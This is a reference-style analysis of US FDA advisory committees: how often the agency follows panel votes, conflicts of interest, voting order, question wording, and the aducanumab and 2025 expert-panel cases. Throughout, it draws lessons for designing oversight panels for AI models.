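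Audrey Zhang suggested to BioWorld (2019) that the FDA tends not to take new actions of any kind, perhaps to protect its credibility. This would explain the one-year result, in which the agency was slow both to approve products and to add warnings. The FDA can also ask a sponsor for more studies and wait, whereas a panel has to vote on the file it has. The same inertia that keeps a new drug off the market would leave an already deployed AI system running.

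An agreement rate means little without its counting rule. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, cite a federal database in which the FDA fully follows 84% of its committees' recommendations and partly follows another 10%. Counting partial adoption as agreement gives 94%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found 78% agreement in a sample of votes. An AI company that reported how often it followed its advisers could choose among similar rules, and would presumably prefer one that gave a higher rate.

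### How much agreement would arise by chance

Some agreement is inevitable when both parties usually favour approval. Panels supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the later study (71.0%), and the FDA eventually approved 162 (78.3%). Suppose the agency had ignored the votes and picked its 162 approvals at random. The two would still have agreed on many drugs:

- both in favour: 0.710 × 0.783 = 0.556
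- both against: 0.290 × 0.217 = 0.063
- agreement by chance: 0.556 + 0.063 = 0.619, or about 62%

The actual agreement rate for these drugs was 182 out of 207, or 87.9%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance by measuring how far the actual rate has moved from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. It is 0 if there is no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 if the two always agree. Here it is

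(0.879 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) = 0.260 / 0.381 ≈ 0.68.

Daval and colleagues did not correct for chance agreement; the kappa values here are this reference's own calculations from their counts. Agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The one-year counts give almost the same kappa, 0.69, even though the balance between strict and lenient decisions was very different.

An older sample supports the result. Ma, Singh and colleagues, in *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, studied 63 votes on new drugs from 2001 to 2010. The FDA approved 43 of the 49 drugs that panels endorsed and two of the 14 that they did not. The same arithmetic gives 87% agreement, compared with 62% expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.67.

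Someone who predicted, without knowing the votes, that the FDA would approve all 207 drugs would have been right about 78% of them. Knowing the votes raises that to 88%, a gain of about 10 percentage points, which is much less than the headline rate might suggest.

Figures for single years are less reliable because there are so few votes. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports one consultancy's count, in which the FDA agreed with 94% of recommendations in 2021 and all of them in 2022. In 2025 it went against three of seven, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after unfavourable votes, and rejected a third product after a favourable one. The disagreement rate from 2020 to 2024 was 16%. At that rate, the chance of three or more disagreements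 in seven votes would be about 9%, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence that the agency has changed.

### Four explanations for the same figure

Kappa removes only the agreement that comes from both sides approving most drugs, so it cannot show that the panel influenced the agency. Daval and colleagues acknowledged that the advisers may often convince the FDA, that they may accurately predict what it was going to do, or that the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. The panel and the agency may also agree because they have read the same evidence.

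An agency and its panel could agree often because they see the same evidence, even if the agency never reads the panel's votes. If every file pointed towards one answer, and the panel and the agency each reached that answer 94% of the time with independent errors, they would agree in about 89% of cases (0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887).

However, the agency sometimes has evidence that its panel lacks. When the FDA approved selinexor against an 8–5 vote, it relied partly on confidential early data from the trial that the panel had wanted it to wait for, MedCity News reported. In such cases, the agency may disagree because it has more information, not because it disregards the panel's judgement. But when the data are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency had a good reason.

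Members who have served for years may also predict the agency's decision, because they know what it usually accepts. Others may defer to the staff analysis in their file, and if the FDA then follows the panel, it is largely agreeing with its own employees.

Some evidence suggests that panels persuade the FDA. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 empirical studies and found only one designed to estimate the influence of committee votes. That study, by Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer (2011), examined FDA decisions from 1997 to 2006. It modelled the agency's choice to consult a committee as well as its final decision, because the products the agency sends to panels are not a random sample. When a larger share of members voted for approval, the FDA was more likely to approve the product and did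 so sooner.

A good drug attracts more favorable votes, but it would also be approved faster without a panel. Statistical controls correct for this only as far as they measure the quality of the evidence, and Forrest and colleagues noted that few of the studies took the clinical evidence into account alongside the other factors they tested. The same problem affects a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the FDA agreed less often with divided panels. A near-unanimous vote may be harder to resist, but it may also mean that the answer was obvious. Zhang and colleagues found that media coverage, statements by public speakers and members' conflicts of interest were not associated with the FDA disagreeing with its panel.

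The last explanation, that the agency arranges the panel, is the most damaging to the idea of independent oversight. Daval and Kesselheim (2023) point out in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* that FDA leaders decide whether to convene a committee and what to ask it, and do not routinely explain either choice. Forrest and colleagues warn that if the agency convenes panels selectively, some of the observed agreement may result from that selection. The scope for selection has grown, since panels reviewed 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 but only 6% in 2021.

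Ma and colleagues argued that the FDA was not screening out the clear cases before choosing what to send to panels. Panels in their sample endorsed 78% of the drugs, close to the agency's overall approval rate of about 75%. But an agency could send panels a normal mix of strong and weak drugs and still choose the ones on which it expected the members to agree with it.

### Temporary members as a partial test

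The FDA recruits temporary members for particular meetings, so their votes can help show whether the agency chooses members to get the recommendation it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 drug meetings at which temporary members cast half of the votes. It treats the temporary and permanent members as two separate panels and compares each panel's recommendation with what the FDA did in the next 12 months.

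The full panels agreed with the FDA in 85.2% of cases. Temporary members alone would have agreed in 87.5% and permanent members alone in 80.7%. Choosing temporary members who shared the agency's views could produce a gap in this direction, but a gap of this size could also easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.22).

The meetings in which the two groups split are more suggestive. In seven meetings, the permanent members opposed a new drug or use, the temporary members supported it, and the FDA approved it. In only one meeting did the FDA approve a new drug or use that only the temporary members had opposed. When temporary members disagreed with the agency, they were also more likely than permanent members to support keeping a drug available, a statistically significant difference.

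One innocent explanation is that the FDA chooses temporary members for their expertise in the matter at hand, and doctors who treat a disease every week may see more value in another treatment for it. Chaudhry and colleagues could not account for such differences in expertise, or for any effect members had on one another. Their results are compatible with the agency having arranged the panels to some extent, but are far from proving it.

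### What data would separate the explanations

The most useful missing fact is what the agency intended to do before the panel met. Suppose the agency makes 100 decisions and 88 of them match the panel's vote. The agency's initial view may have differed from the vote in 30 cases, and it changed its mind in 18 of them. Or the two may have differed in only 12 cases, and the agency never changed its mind. The agreement rate is 88% either way, but the panel altered 18 decisions in the first scenario and none in the second.

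FDA staff could record a provisional decision, with reasons, before each panel meeting and release it later. Researchers would then know how often the agency moved towards the panel's vote. They would still need to rule out other causes, such as new data. Staff might also write the record differently if they knew it would become public.

The agency could ask members both what it should do and what they expect it to do, to separate their advice from their predictions. It could also give the same file to a second group of experts and keep their votes sealed until after the decision. If the sealed votes matched the agency's decisions as often as the real panel's did, shared evidence would probably explain most of the agreement. If the real panel's votes matched more often, that would suggest the panel influenced the agency, provided the agency had assigned experts to the two groups at random.

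Random selection would also help to detect arrangement. The FDA could draw some temporary members by lot from a pool of qualified people, or send a random sample of new drugs to panels, and see whether agreement fell. This could work without randomising the hardest decisions. But even with a few dozen meetings a year, it would take a long time to get a clear answer, and the FDA's drug committees met only 18 times in 2021.

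Past votes offer an easier but weaker test. A drug that wins 7 to 6 probably has similar evidence behind it to one that loses 6 to 7. If the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, that would suggest the majority itself matters. However, close votes are rare. In Ma and colleagues' sample, support fell between one third and two thirds at only about 13% of meetings. An agency might also reasonably treat both results as a split panel, and the test would then show no effect even if the members' arguments had influenced the decision.

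Written reasons from the agency would show some of what the votes cannot. The FDA sometimes acknowledges a panel's recommendation in the documents that accompany an approval, and it published a short response to the committee's points when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab over its panel's objections. According to Daval and Kesselheim, it does not respond to the panel when it declines to approve a product. There is then no public account of whether the advice played any part in the refusal.

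### Another agency, and whether the panels are right

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has a panel that advises it on which treatments to cover. *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests* (Lavertu, Walters and Weimer, 2012) compared the panel's votes with Medicare's coverage decisions from 2005 to 2009. The votes of scientific experts correlated with the decisions, and those of guest experts seemed to carry the most weight when the committee was divided. This fits the finding that the FDA departs more often from split panels. A divided vote leaves an agency more room to choose, and it may then look to the members with the most specialised knowledge. As in the FDA studies, though, votes and decisions could correlate because both were based on the same evidence.

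Even if an agency follows its panel, the panel may give bad advice. Canen and Iaryczower tried to estimate how often FDA committees are right, using transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020. In their model, members learn about a product from presenters' answers to their questions, then vote based on what they have learned and how they weigh the risk of recommending a bad product against the risk of rejecting a good one. The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four.

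These estimates depend on the model, which infers a product's quality from what people said about it at the meeting rather than from what later happened to patients. The four weakest committees did very well at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and badly at the other. Canen and Iaryczower attribute their low scores almost entirely to members' preferences rather than to poor information. A committee that considers a harmful drug far worse than a missed cure will reject some good drugs on purpose, and a measure that weights both mistakes equally will count those rejections as inaccuracy.

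## How members vote: money, order and the wording of questions

A committee's recommendation combines its members' votes, which may depend on more than the evidence. FDA transcripts record each member's vote by name, so researchers can compare votes with members' financial ties, what colleagues had already said, and the exact question the agency asked. None of the studies of these votes is an experiment, so they are better evidence of which members vote differently than of why.

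### Ties to the sponsor

A member has a conflict of interest when a financial stake or relationship could bias the vote. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor voted in its favour more often than members with no ties. The odds ratio was 1.49, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to about 60%.

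The lean was much stronger among members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor but none of its competitors. Their odds ratio was 4.97, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no lean.

The estimate for advisory boards is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 15. The contrast between exclusive and mixed ties is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The interval and the 37% are rough calculations from the published p-values. The safest conclusion is that a seat on the sponsor's own board is a warning sign, and that other ties may or may not be.

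Money may not be the cause of the yes votes, because a company tends to recruit advisers who already think well of its product and might have voted yes without being paid. This makes little difference to a panel's independence, since in both cases the sponsor has helped select the member's opinion.

Some declared interests may also be worth very little. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies involved. On average, then, a member with a few shares gains little from a favourable vote, although share prices could still move sharply at companies that depend on one product.

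### Why barring every tie can backfire

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with a conflict under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with a conflict under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. The study found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise.

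Both results can be true if the broader measure mostly picks up experienced specialists and specialists are harder to persuade. The invented figures below show how this could work for 100 members.

| Group | Members | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with close ties to the sponsor | 10 | 70% |
| Specialists with other industry ties | 40 | 55% |
| Less specialised members with no ties | 50 | 65% |

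Only the ten members close to the sponsor count as conflicted under a narrow definition. They vote yes 70% of the time, compared with about 61% for everyone else. All 50 specialists count as conflicted under a broad definition, and they vote yes 58% of the time, compared with 65% for the rest. Barring all 50 would remove every specialist from the panel and raise the overall share of yes votes from 61.5% to 65%.

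Something similar may have happened at the FDA. The agency can grant waivers that let members with conflicts of interest take part, and in 2007 Congress capped their number. Cooper and Golec found that when Congress in effect excluded conflicted members, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but the FDA still grants few waivers. GAO reports that from 2015 to 2024 the annual number ranged from zero to almost 4% of meeting participants.

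Replacing one kind of expert with another won't necessarily improve a committee's recommendations either. Canen and Iaryczower used their model of FDA committees to simulate replacing the members with government scientists or with people from leading research institutions. Neither change improved recommendations in every case, because the effect depended on how good a committee's information was and how its members weighed the two kinds of mistake.

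### Ties that reach a panel indirectly

Conflict rules focus on money paid to members themselves. Patient and consumer representatives seldom receive any, but many help run advocacy groups that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the affiliations of the representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from a drug company that year. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the product under review.

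The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they found none. Members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meetings. On the FDA's disclosure form, such ties belong under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups.

These figures measure how common the ties are, not whether they change votes. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, found that patient representatives were about five percentage points more likely than other members to vote yes, and consumer representatives about nine points less likely. Patient representatives may favour a new treatment whether or not their group has received a donation. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare how representatives of funded and unfunded groups vote on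 similar products.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the FDA handles members' conflicts of interest. GAO found that the agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019, including a ten-step procedure for deciding who could take part, and had not replaced it by March 2026. Congress had required such guidance more than 13 years earlier. The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a time frame for publishing the guidance.

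The FDA publishes only some of the outcomes of its conflict-of-interest reviews. For 17 meetings of the opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, it sent 496 invitations. The review led to 15 recusals, in which a member with a conflict stayed away, and one waiver, for a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency also gave seven authorisations to members whose relationships might make them look partial. It published the waiver but not the authorisations, the category that would cover work for a group the sponsor funds. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to publish the authorisations too, but agency officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit it.

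Members also hear from the public, and many of those speakers have conflicts of interest too. According to PharmaVoice, a trade publication, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham examined 1,481 public testimonies over nine years. Speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of them. Common conflicts include travel and lodging paid for by the drug's maker. The FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it. Of all the testimonies, 82% supported approval.

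Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, an odds ratio of roughly 2. Earlier studies found a bigger gap. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reported odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1 for speakers and mixed evidence on whether members' own conflicts were linked to their votes. Nobody has shown that the testimony sways the panel, but a sponsor with no ties to any member can still change what the panel hears by paying satisfied patients' fares.

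### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, FDA committee members voted aloud in turn, so all but the first knew how some colleagues had voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chair picked to vote first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, at first often by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010) report in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that the FDA wanted to stop early votes from building momentum, particularly in front of a passionate audience.

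Following a colleague can be rational. Suppose a member puts the chance that a drug deserves approval at 40%, and votes yes only if that chance is above 58%, the average threshold in Newham and Midjord's estimates. A colleague who is right 80% of the time then votes yes. The member's odds rise from 0.4/0.6 to (0.4/0.6) × (0.8/0.2) = 2.67, a chance of about 73%, so the member votes yes too. That vote is more likely to be correct, but the tally no longer reflects the member's doubts. The next voter may mistake the two yes votes for independent opinions.

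Herding is hard to measure because members who read the same file will often agree without copying one another. Newham and Midjord studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions, cast before and after panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how members judge when they cannot see other votes. They then used the order of the earlier votes to help estimate how many members took their colleagues' votes into account.

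About half of members did so. Only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. Even this small share makes unanimous results more common. In simulations where approval was equally likely to be right or wrong, 25% of votes were unanimous when members voted in turn and 9% when they voted at once. In the records, unanimity fell from 48% to 29% after the change to voting at once.

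Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% versus 38%). The FDA relies heavily on temporary members, so it had more to gain from simultaneous voting than a body with a stable membership would.

Panos Markou and Tian Heong Chan think that copying is only part of the explanation. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they argue that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes have less reason to question those colleagues beforehand. They studied transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured the range of meaning in the words spoken at each meeting. After the change, discussions became broader, speaking time became more even, and the share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. They estimate that broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity.

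The recommendations may have improved as well. Under the old procedure, six of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that panels endorsed and the FDA approved were later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness, compared with five of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. These counts are small, and drugs approved later have had less time for problems to appear. When Markou and Chan adjusted for the difference in time, they found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals. They still found a significant fall in new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label, among drugs originally approved without one.

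All FDA committees switched to simultaneous voting at the same time, which leaves no control group, and Congress restricted waivers at about the same time, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate. In Newham and Midjord's data, the share of yes votes fell from 66% to 61% after the voting change, whereas Cooper and Golec found that votes for approval rose after the waiver restrictions. Neither finding is secure, but both could be right because the studies cover different votes and adjust for different things.

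Markou and Chan also found that discussions ranged more widely when members declared larger financial conflicts. They suggest this is because the FDA admits people with such conflicts only when they have rare expertise. This supports the view that a panel with no financial ties would know less.

Members who vote simultaneously are still not independent, because they have already spent hours listening to one another. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices, found that members whose seats meant they spoke later were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. If members were simply following earlier speakers, those who spoke later would be in the majority more often. One possible explanation is that early speakers set the direction of the discussion and win over most of the room. The study covered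 only non-unanimous votes on a single panel, but it suggests that a chair who hides the votes should also vary who speaks first.

### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Another drawback of voting aloud was that members could answer a question of their own. In February 2005 the FDA asked a joint panel of 32 members whether the balance of risks and benefits supported selling Vioxx in the United States. Its maker had withdrawn the drug the year before. Seventeen members said yes, but one meant only at a lower dose, another meant only for children, and two said "yes, with restrictions". Urfalino and Costa treat these four as answers to a different question. Without them, 13 of the 32 members would have voted yes, which is less than a majority.

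Voting by button gives a clearer count, but a member who favours a lower dose must still choose yes or no. That condition now appears only in the member's explanation afterwards, so anyone who reads only the result will miss it. The published vote is therefore easiest to interpret when the question already specifies the dose, the patients and any restrictions.

Members do not seem to find a yes-or-no choice very hard. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) covers 990 statements in which members of the FDA's cancer drug committee explained their votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 92 (9.3%) expressed any difficulty in deciding. In one of them, a member said, "It was 51-49 in my head." The most common reasons for difficulty were doubts about analyses that the sponsor had devised after seeing the trial data, and patients'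 need for new treatments. Greenberg and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no votes capture members' views in most cases.

Members expressed difficulty more often with some questions than with others. When the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, about 4% of the statements expressed difficulty. The share was about 9% when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 19% when it asked whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, but struggled because the question was about benefits and risks. Questions that look interchangeable may therefore produce different votes.

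The study counted only the difficulty that members mentioned in public, so a member who confidently answered the wrong question would not appear in the count. The wordings were also not assigned at random, and the FDA may ask about withdrawal when the evidence is less clear. A direct test would give matched groups of experts the same file with different questions.

Medicare's advisory panel eventually switched from yes-or-no votes to rating the evidence, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. Sean Tunis, who worked with the panel, told a conference that experts would share their concerns about the evidence in private, but almost none would repeat them at a microphone. He said that rating the evidence allowed the panel to give an assessment without making the decision. A scale also records doubt that a yes or no hides, although the agency then has to decide how to interpret an average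 of, say, 3.2 out of 5.

FDA advisers want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of the 30 current and former members interviewed gave voting on products the highest score for importance. Robert Califf, who was FDA commissioner at the time, preferred open discussion and disparaged what he called the "gladiator vote", according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. Without a vote, though, it would be much harder to spot when the FDA departs from a panel's advice, as it did over Zohydro.

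### If most qualified people have worked for AI companies

If most of the people able to judge a general-purpose AI model have worked for a company that makes one, whoever convenes a panel must weigh their knowledge against their ties to those companies. The odds ratios from the drug panels allow a rough comparison, assuming that an expert without ties votes correctly 70% of the time, a less expert member without ties does so 60% of the time, and ties shift votes by as much as Pham-Kanter found.

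| Member | Votes for a safe system | Votes for an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, no ties | 70% | 30% |
| Expert, tied only to the sponsor | 78% | 39% |
| Expert on the sponsor's advisory board only | 92% | 68% |
| Less expert, no ties | 60% | 40% |

On these assumptions, an expert with an ordinary tie to the sponsor approves unsafe systems about as often as a novice with no tie, and recognises safe ones more often. An expert from the sponsor's advisory board is far worse than either at stopping an unsafe system. Banning the sponsor's current advisers would therefore remove the greatest danger with little loss of expertise, while banning everyone who has ever worked in the industry might leave the panel worse off. The case for the broader ban would be stronger if the gap in expertise were smaller or if ties to AI companies had a stronger effect, as they might if former employees still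 held shares worth far more than a doctor's consulting fees.

Ties to several competing companies may also be less reassuring on an AI panel than on a medical one. A vote on one drug can help its sponsor at a competitor's expense, so a member who has worked for both may have no favourite. But if a panel's advice on one AI model sets the standard for all of them, every developer could gain from leniency. A member who has worked for three developers would then lean towards leniency, just as a member who has worked for one would.

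A convening body could also hear from specialists with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. The FDA does this with guest speakers, 22 of whom presented at the opioid meetings that GAO reviewed. The voting members would still need to know enough to question these specialists, and who pays them. If AI companies fund research institutes and campaign groups, the disclosure form should ask about the donors to a member's organisation as well as the member's own income.

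Herding could be worse on an AI panel than at the FDA. Many members would be serving for the first time, and if only two or three had the technical background, the others would have good reason to follow these specialists. Simultaneous voting would hide the specialists' votes, but the other members would already have heard their opinions in the discussion. The panel could ask members to write down a provisional view before the specialists speak, which would at least show who later changed their mind.

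Asking a panel "Is this model safe?" would risk the same trouble as the Vioxx question, because one member might take "safe" to mean safe for drafting letters and another safe for running a company's computer systems. A panel would give clearer advice if it voted separately on each named use and each proposed restriction. Cancer drug advisers found it hardest to decide whether to withdraw something already in use, which suggests that a panel would also do better to vote before a model is released.

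## Who calls the panel, picks its members and sets its questions

The body that convenes a panel usually also picks its members and writes its questions. Conflict rules and voting procedures matter only once someone has called a meeting, and several recent US cases depended on what officials did before then. Officials never convened the panel, asked it about something other than the basis for their decision, consulted a different group, or replaced the members.

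### Fewer meetings at the FDA

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. *Unwanted Advice* (2022), an earlier study also led by Daval, counted how many newly approved drugs had first gone before a panel. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that 114 of 482 drugs, or 24%, had done so from 2010 to 2021. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* gives the share as 55% in 2010, 59% in 2011 and 6% in 2021.

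The 6% figure covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it excludes any that a panel helped to stop. The number of meetings does not have this problem, and it still fell by almost two thirds.

Meetings held only for discussion, often of trial design, fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021. This loss may be more serious than it looks, because a panel that meets after the trial can criticize an easy test but can no longer ask for a harder one.

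Public Citizen notes that US law requires the FDA to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or give written reasons for not doing so. Having to give reasons does little to limit the agency's choice. For drugs and biological products, the FDA has complete discretion over whether to convene a committee, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*.

Daval and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for the decline. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the FDA may have become more selective about when to hold them. It may also rely more on its own reviewers or on experts from industry. The pandemic disrupted the agency's work, although the FDA could hold meetings online fairly easily. Any of these reasons could apply even if the FDA was not trying to avoid criticism.

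In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine as a booster for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised that dose without reconvening the committee. New data may have justified the change, but the members had no chance to say whether it did.

### Aducanumab: a clear answer to a different question

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, the company concluded that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

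The FDA presented the evidence to its panel on nervous system drugs on 6 November 2020. Unusually, the agency and Biogen had written much of the briefing file together, though it also included a review by an FDA statistician who thought the evidence inadequate. Eleven members voted on the four questions paraphrased in the table.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, viewed alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
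| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the positive trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through its accelerated approval programme. The programme lets the agency rely on a surrogate, a measurement such as a brain scan or blood test that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate here was the removal of amyloid. At the meeting, an FDA official had told the panel that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

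The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* reports that 10 of the panel's 11 members voted against approval. But none of the four questions put to the panel was about approval. The 10 votes were against treating one trial as the main proof that the drug helped patients, and the FDA did not claim to have that proof when it approved the drug. The third question, on which no member voted no, came closest to the eventual basis for approval. It was about whether the drug changed the biology of the disease, and did not cover whether such a change would help patients.

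Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote several of the studies of FDA panels discussed here, so he is a party to a dispute he also studies. A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. Medicare covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, few people took it, and Biogen stopped selling it in 2024.

Some facts support the FDA's decision. Patients had few alternatives, the law allowed approval on a surrogate endpoint, and two later amyloid-clearing drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in trials. Craven reports that *Unwanted Advice* also recommended the agency's written response to the panel as a model for other cases.

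The panel was able to judge the evidence, since its members spotted the weakness in the trials despite a favourable briefing. But it had little effect because the agency changed the grounds for its decision after the meeting. A panel on AI could be bypassed just as easily. A company could ask its advisers whether a model was safe enough for unrestricted release, be told "no", and then release it to millions of people as a "research preview". It could truthfully say that the advisers had never advised against a preview.

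### Expert panels in place of committees

In 2025 the FDA began holding what it called expert panels. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, argued that the traditional committees were "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive", and wanted to rely more on panels that were "spontaneous" but still "robust". Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group in Washington and has taken part in hundreds of committee meetings, quoted these remarks to attack them in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (2025). The table draws on her comparison and on one by Daval and Kesselheim.

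| | Advisory committee | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | about eight hours | about two hours |
| Members | many serve for years | appear once |
| Check for conflicts of interest | before the meeting | none in advance |
| Written evidence | the sponsor's case and the FDA's critique, both public | none published |
| Public comment | about an hour | none |
| Output | discussion of the FDA's questions, usually with a vote | short individual presentations |

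Makary's criticism of the committees has some merit, and Zuckerman concedes several of their faults. Some members do not seem to have read their files, and the FDA sometimes appears to have "stacked the deck" when choosing members. She once heard a member say he would not want his mother to take a product, then saw him vote for it. Others told her they had backed doubtful products because they did not want to seem indifferent to the patients who had testified.

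But the expert panels do not correct these faults. If conflicts of interest are the problem, it makes little sense to stop screening for them. The complaint about expense is also hard to reconcile with the analgesics committee's budget of about $127,000 a year, though that figure probably excludes much of FDA reviewers' work on the briefing documents. Speed is the best argument for the new format, because an unjustified warning can frighten patients away from a useful drug for as long as it stays on the label.

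In the main test case, a panel of 12 experts met in July 2025 to discuss the boxed warnings on hormone therapy for menopause, and in November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings. Makary said that the change was "based on" the panel. But according to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), the members presented their own evidence and opinions one after another, and the FDA did not ask them to deliberate or to answer a particular question. Zuckerman adds that some of the studies cited were outdated, too small or done on rats and mice, and that nobody in the room challenged them.

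The FDA may still have been right about the warnings. Many menopause specialists had wanted the label changed for years, at least for low-dose vaginal oestrogen. But the panel's agreement was poor evidence that the FDA was right. If half the specialists in a field favour a change, the chance that 12 drawn at random would all favour it is about one in 4,000, so unanimity in a random panel would suggest much wider support. An agency that instead invites people whose views it already knows can assemble 12 supporters whether half the field agrees or only a tenth.

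Daval and Kesselheim similarly complained that the FDA was seeking advice after it had decided what to do, from speakers "seemingly handpicked" for their known opinions.

### A gap in the law on advisory committees

Daval and Kesselheim also argued that the panels may break the Federal Advisory Committee Act. When a federal agency seeks advice from an outside group, the Act requires it to announce the meeting beforehand, open it to the public and publish the relevant documents. The group's membership must also be balanced.

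The FDA would probably defend itself by citing a 1993 appeals court ruling that the Act covers a group only if the agency asks it for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". On its web pages about the expert panels, the FDA accordingly states that individual members may offer their own recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim say this exploits a loophole, but they think a court might disregard the wording because the panels seem designed to resemble a real committee and gain its legitimacy.

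Genevieve Kanter, who studies conflicts of interest on FDA committees, told Craven that people who follow the agency generally think the panels are unlawful. She doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. A successful lawsuit might force the FDA to screen for conflicts and publish papers, but the agency could still use the panels to justify positions it had already taken.

If the FDA's reading of the 1993 ruling is right, the ruling rewards agencies for designing worse panels. An agency can escape the Act by keeping its experts from discussing a common question or reaching a joint conclusion, although these activities let members correct one another. Asking the members to deliberate would improve the panels but increase the agency's legal risk.

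### The FDA's partial return to committees

Makary resigned in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, reversed some of his policies, according to RAPS's trade newsletter, *This Week at FDA*. In July, one of the standing committees met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, RAPS reported. On 30 September, the agency announced a national search for new committee members and called advisory committees "a cornerstone" of its work (FDA, 2026).

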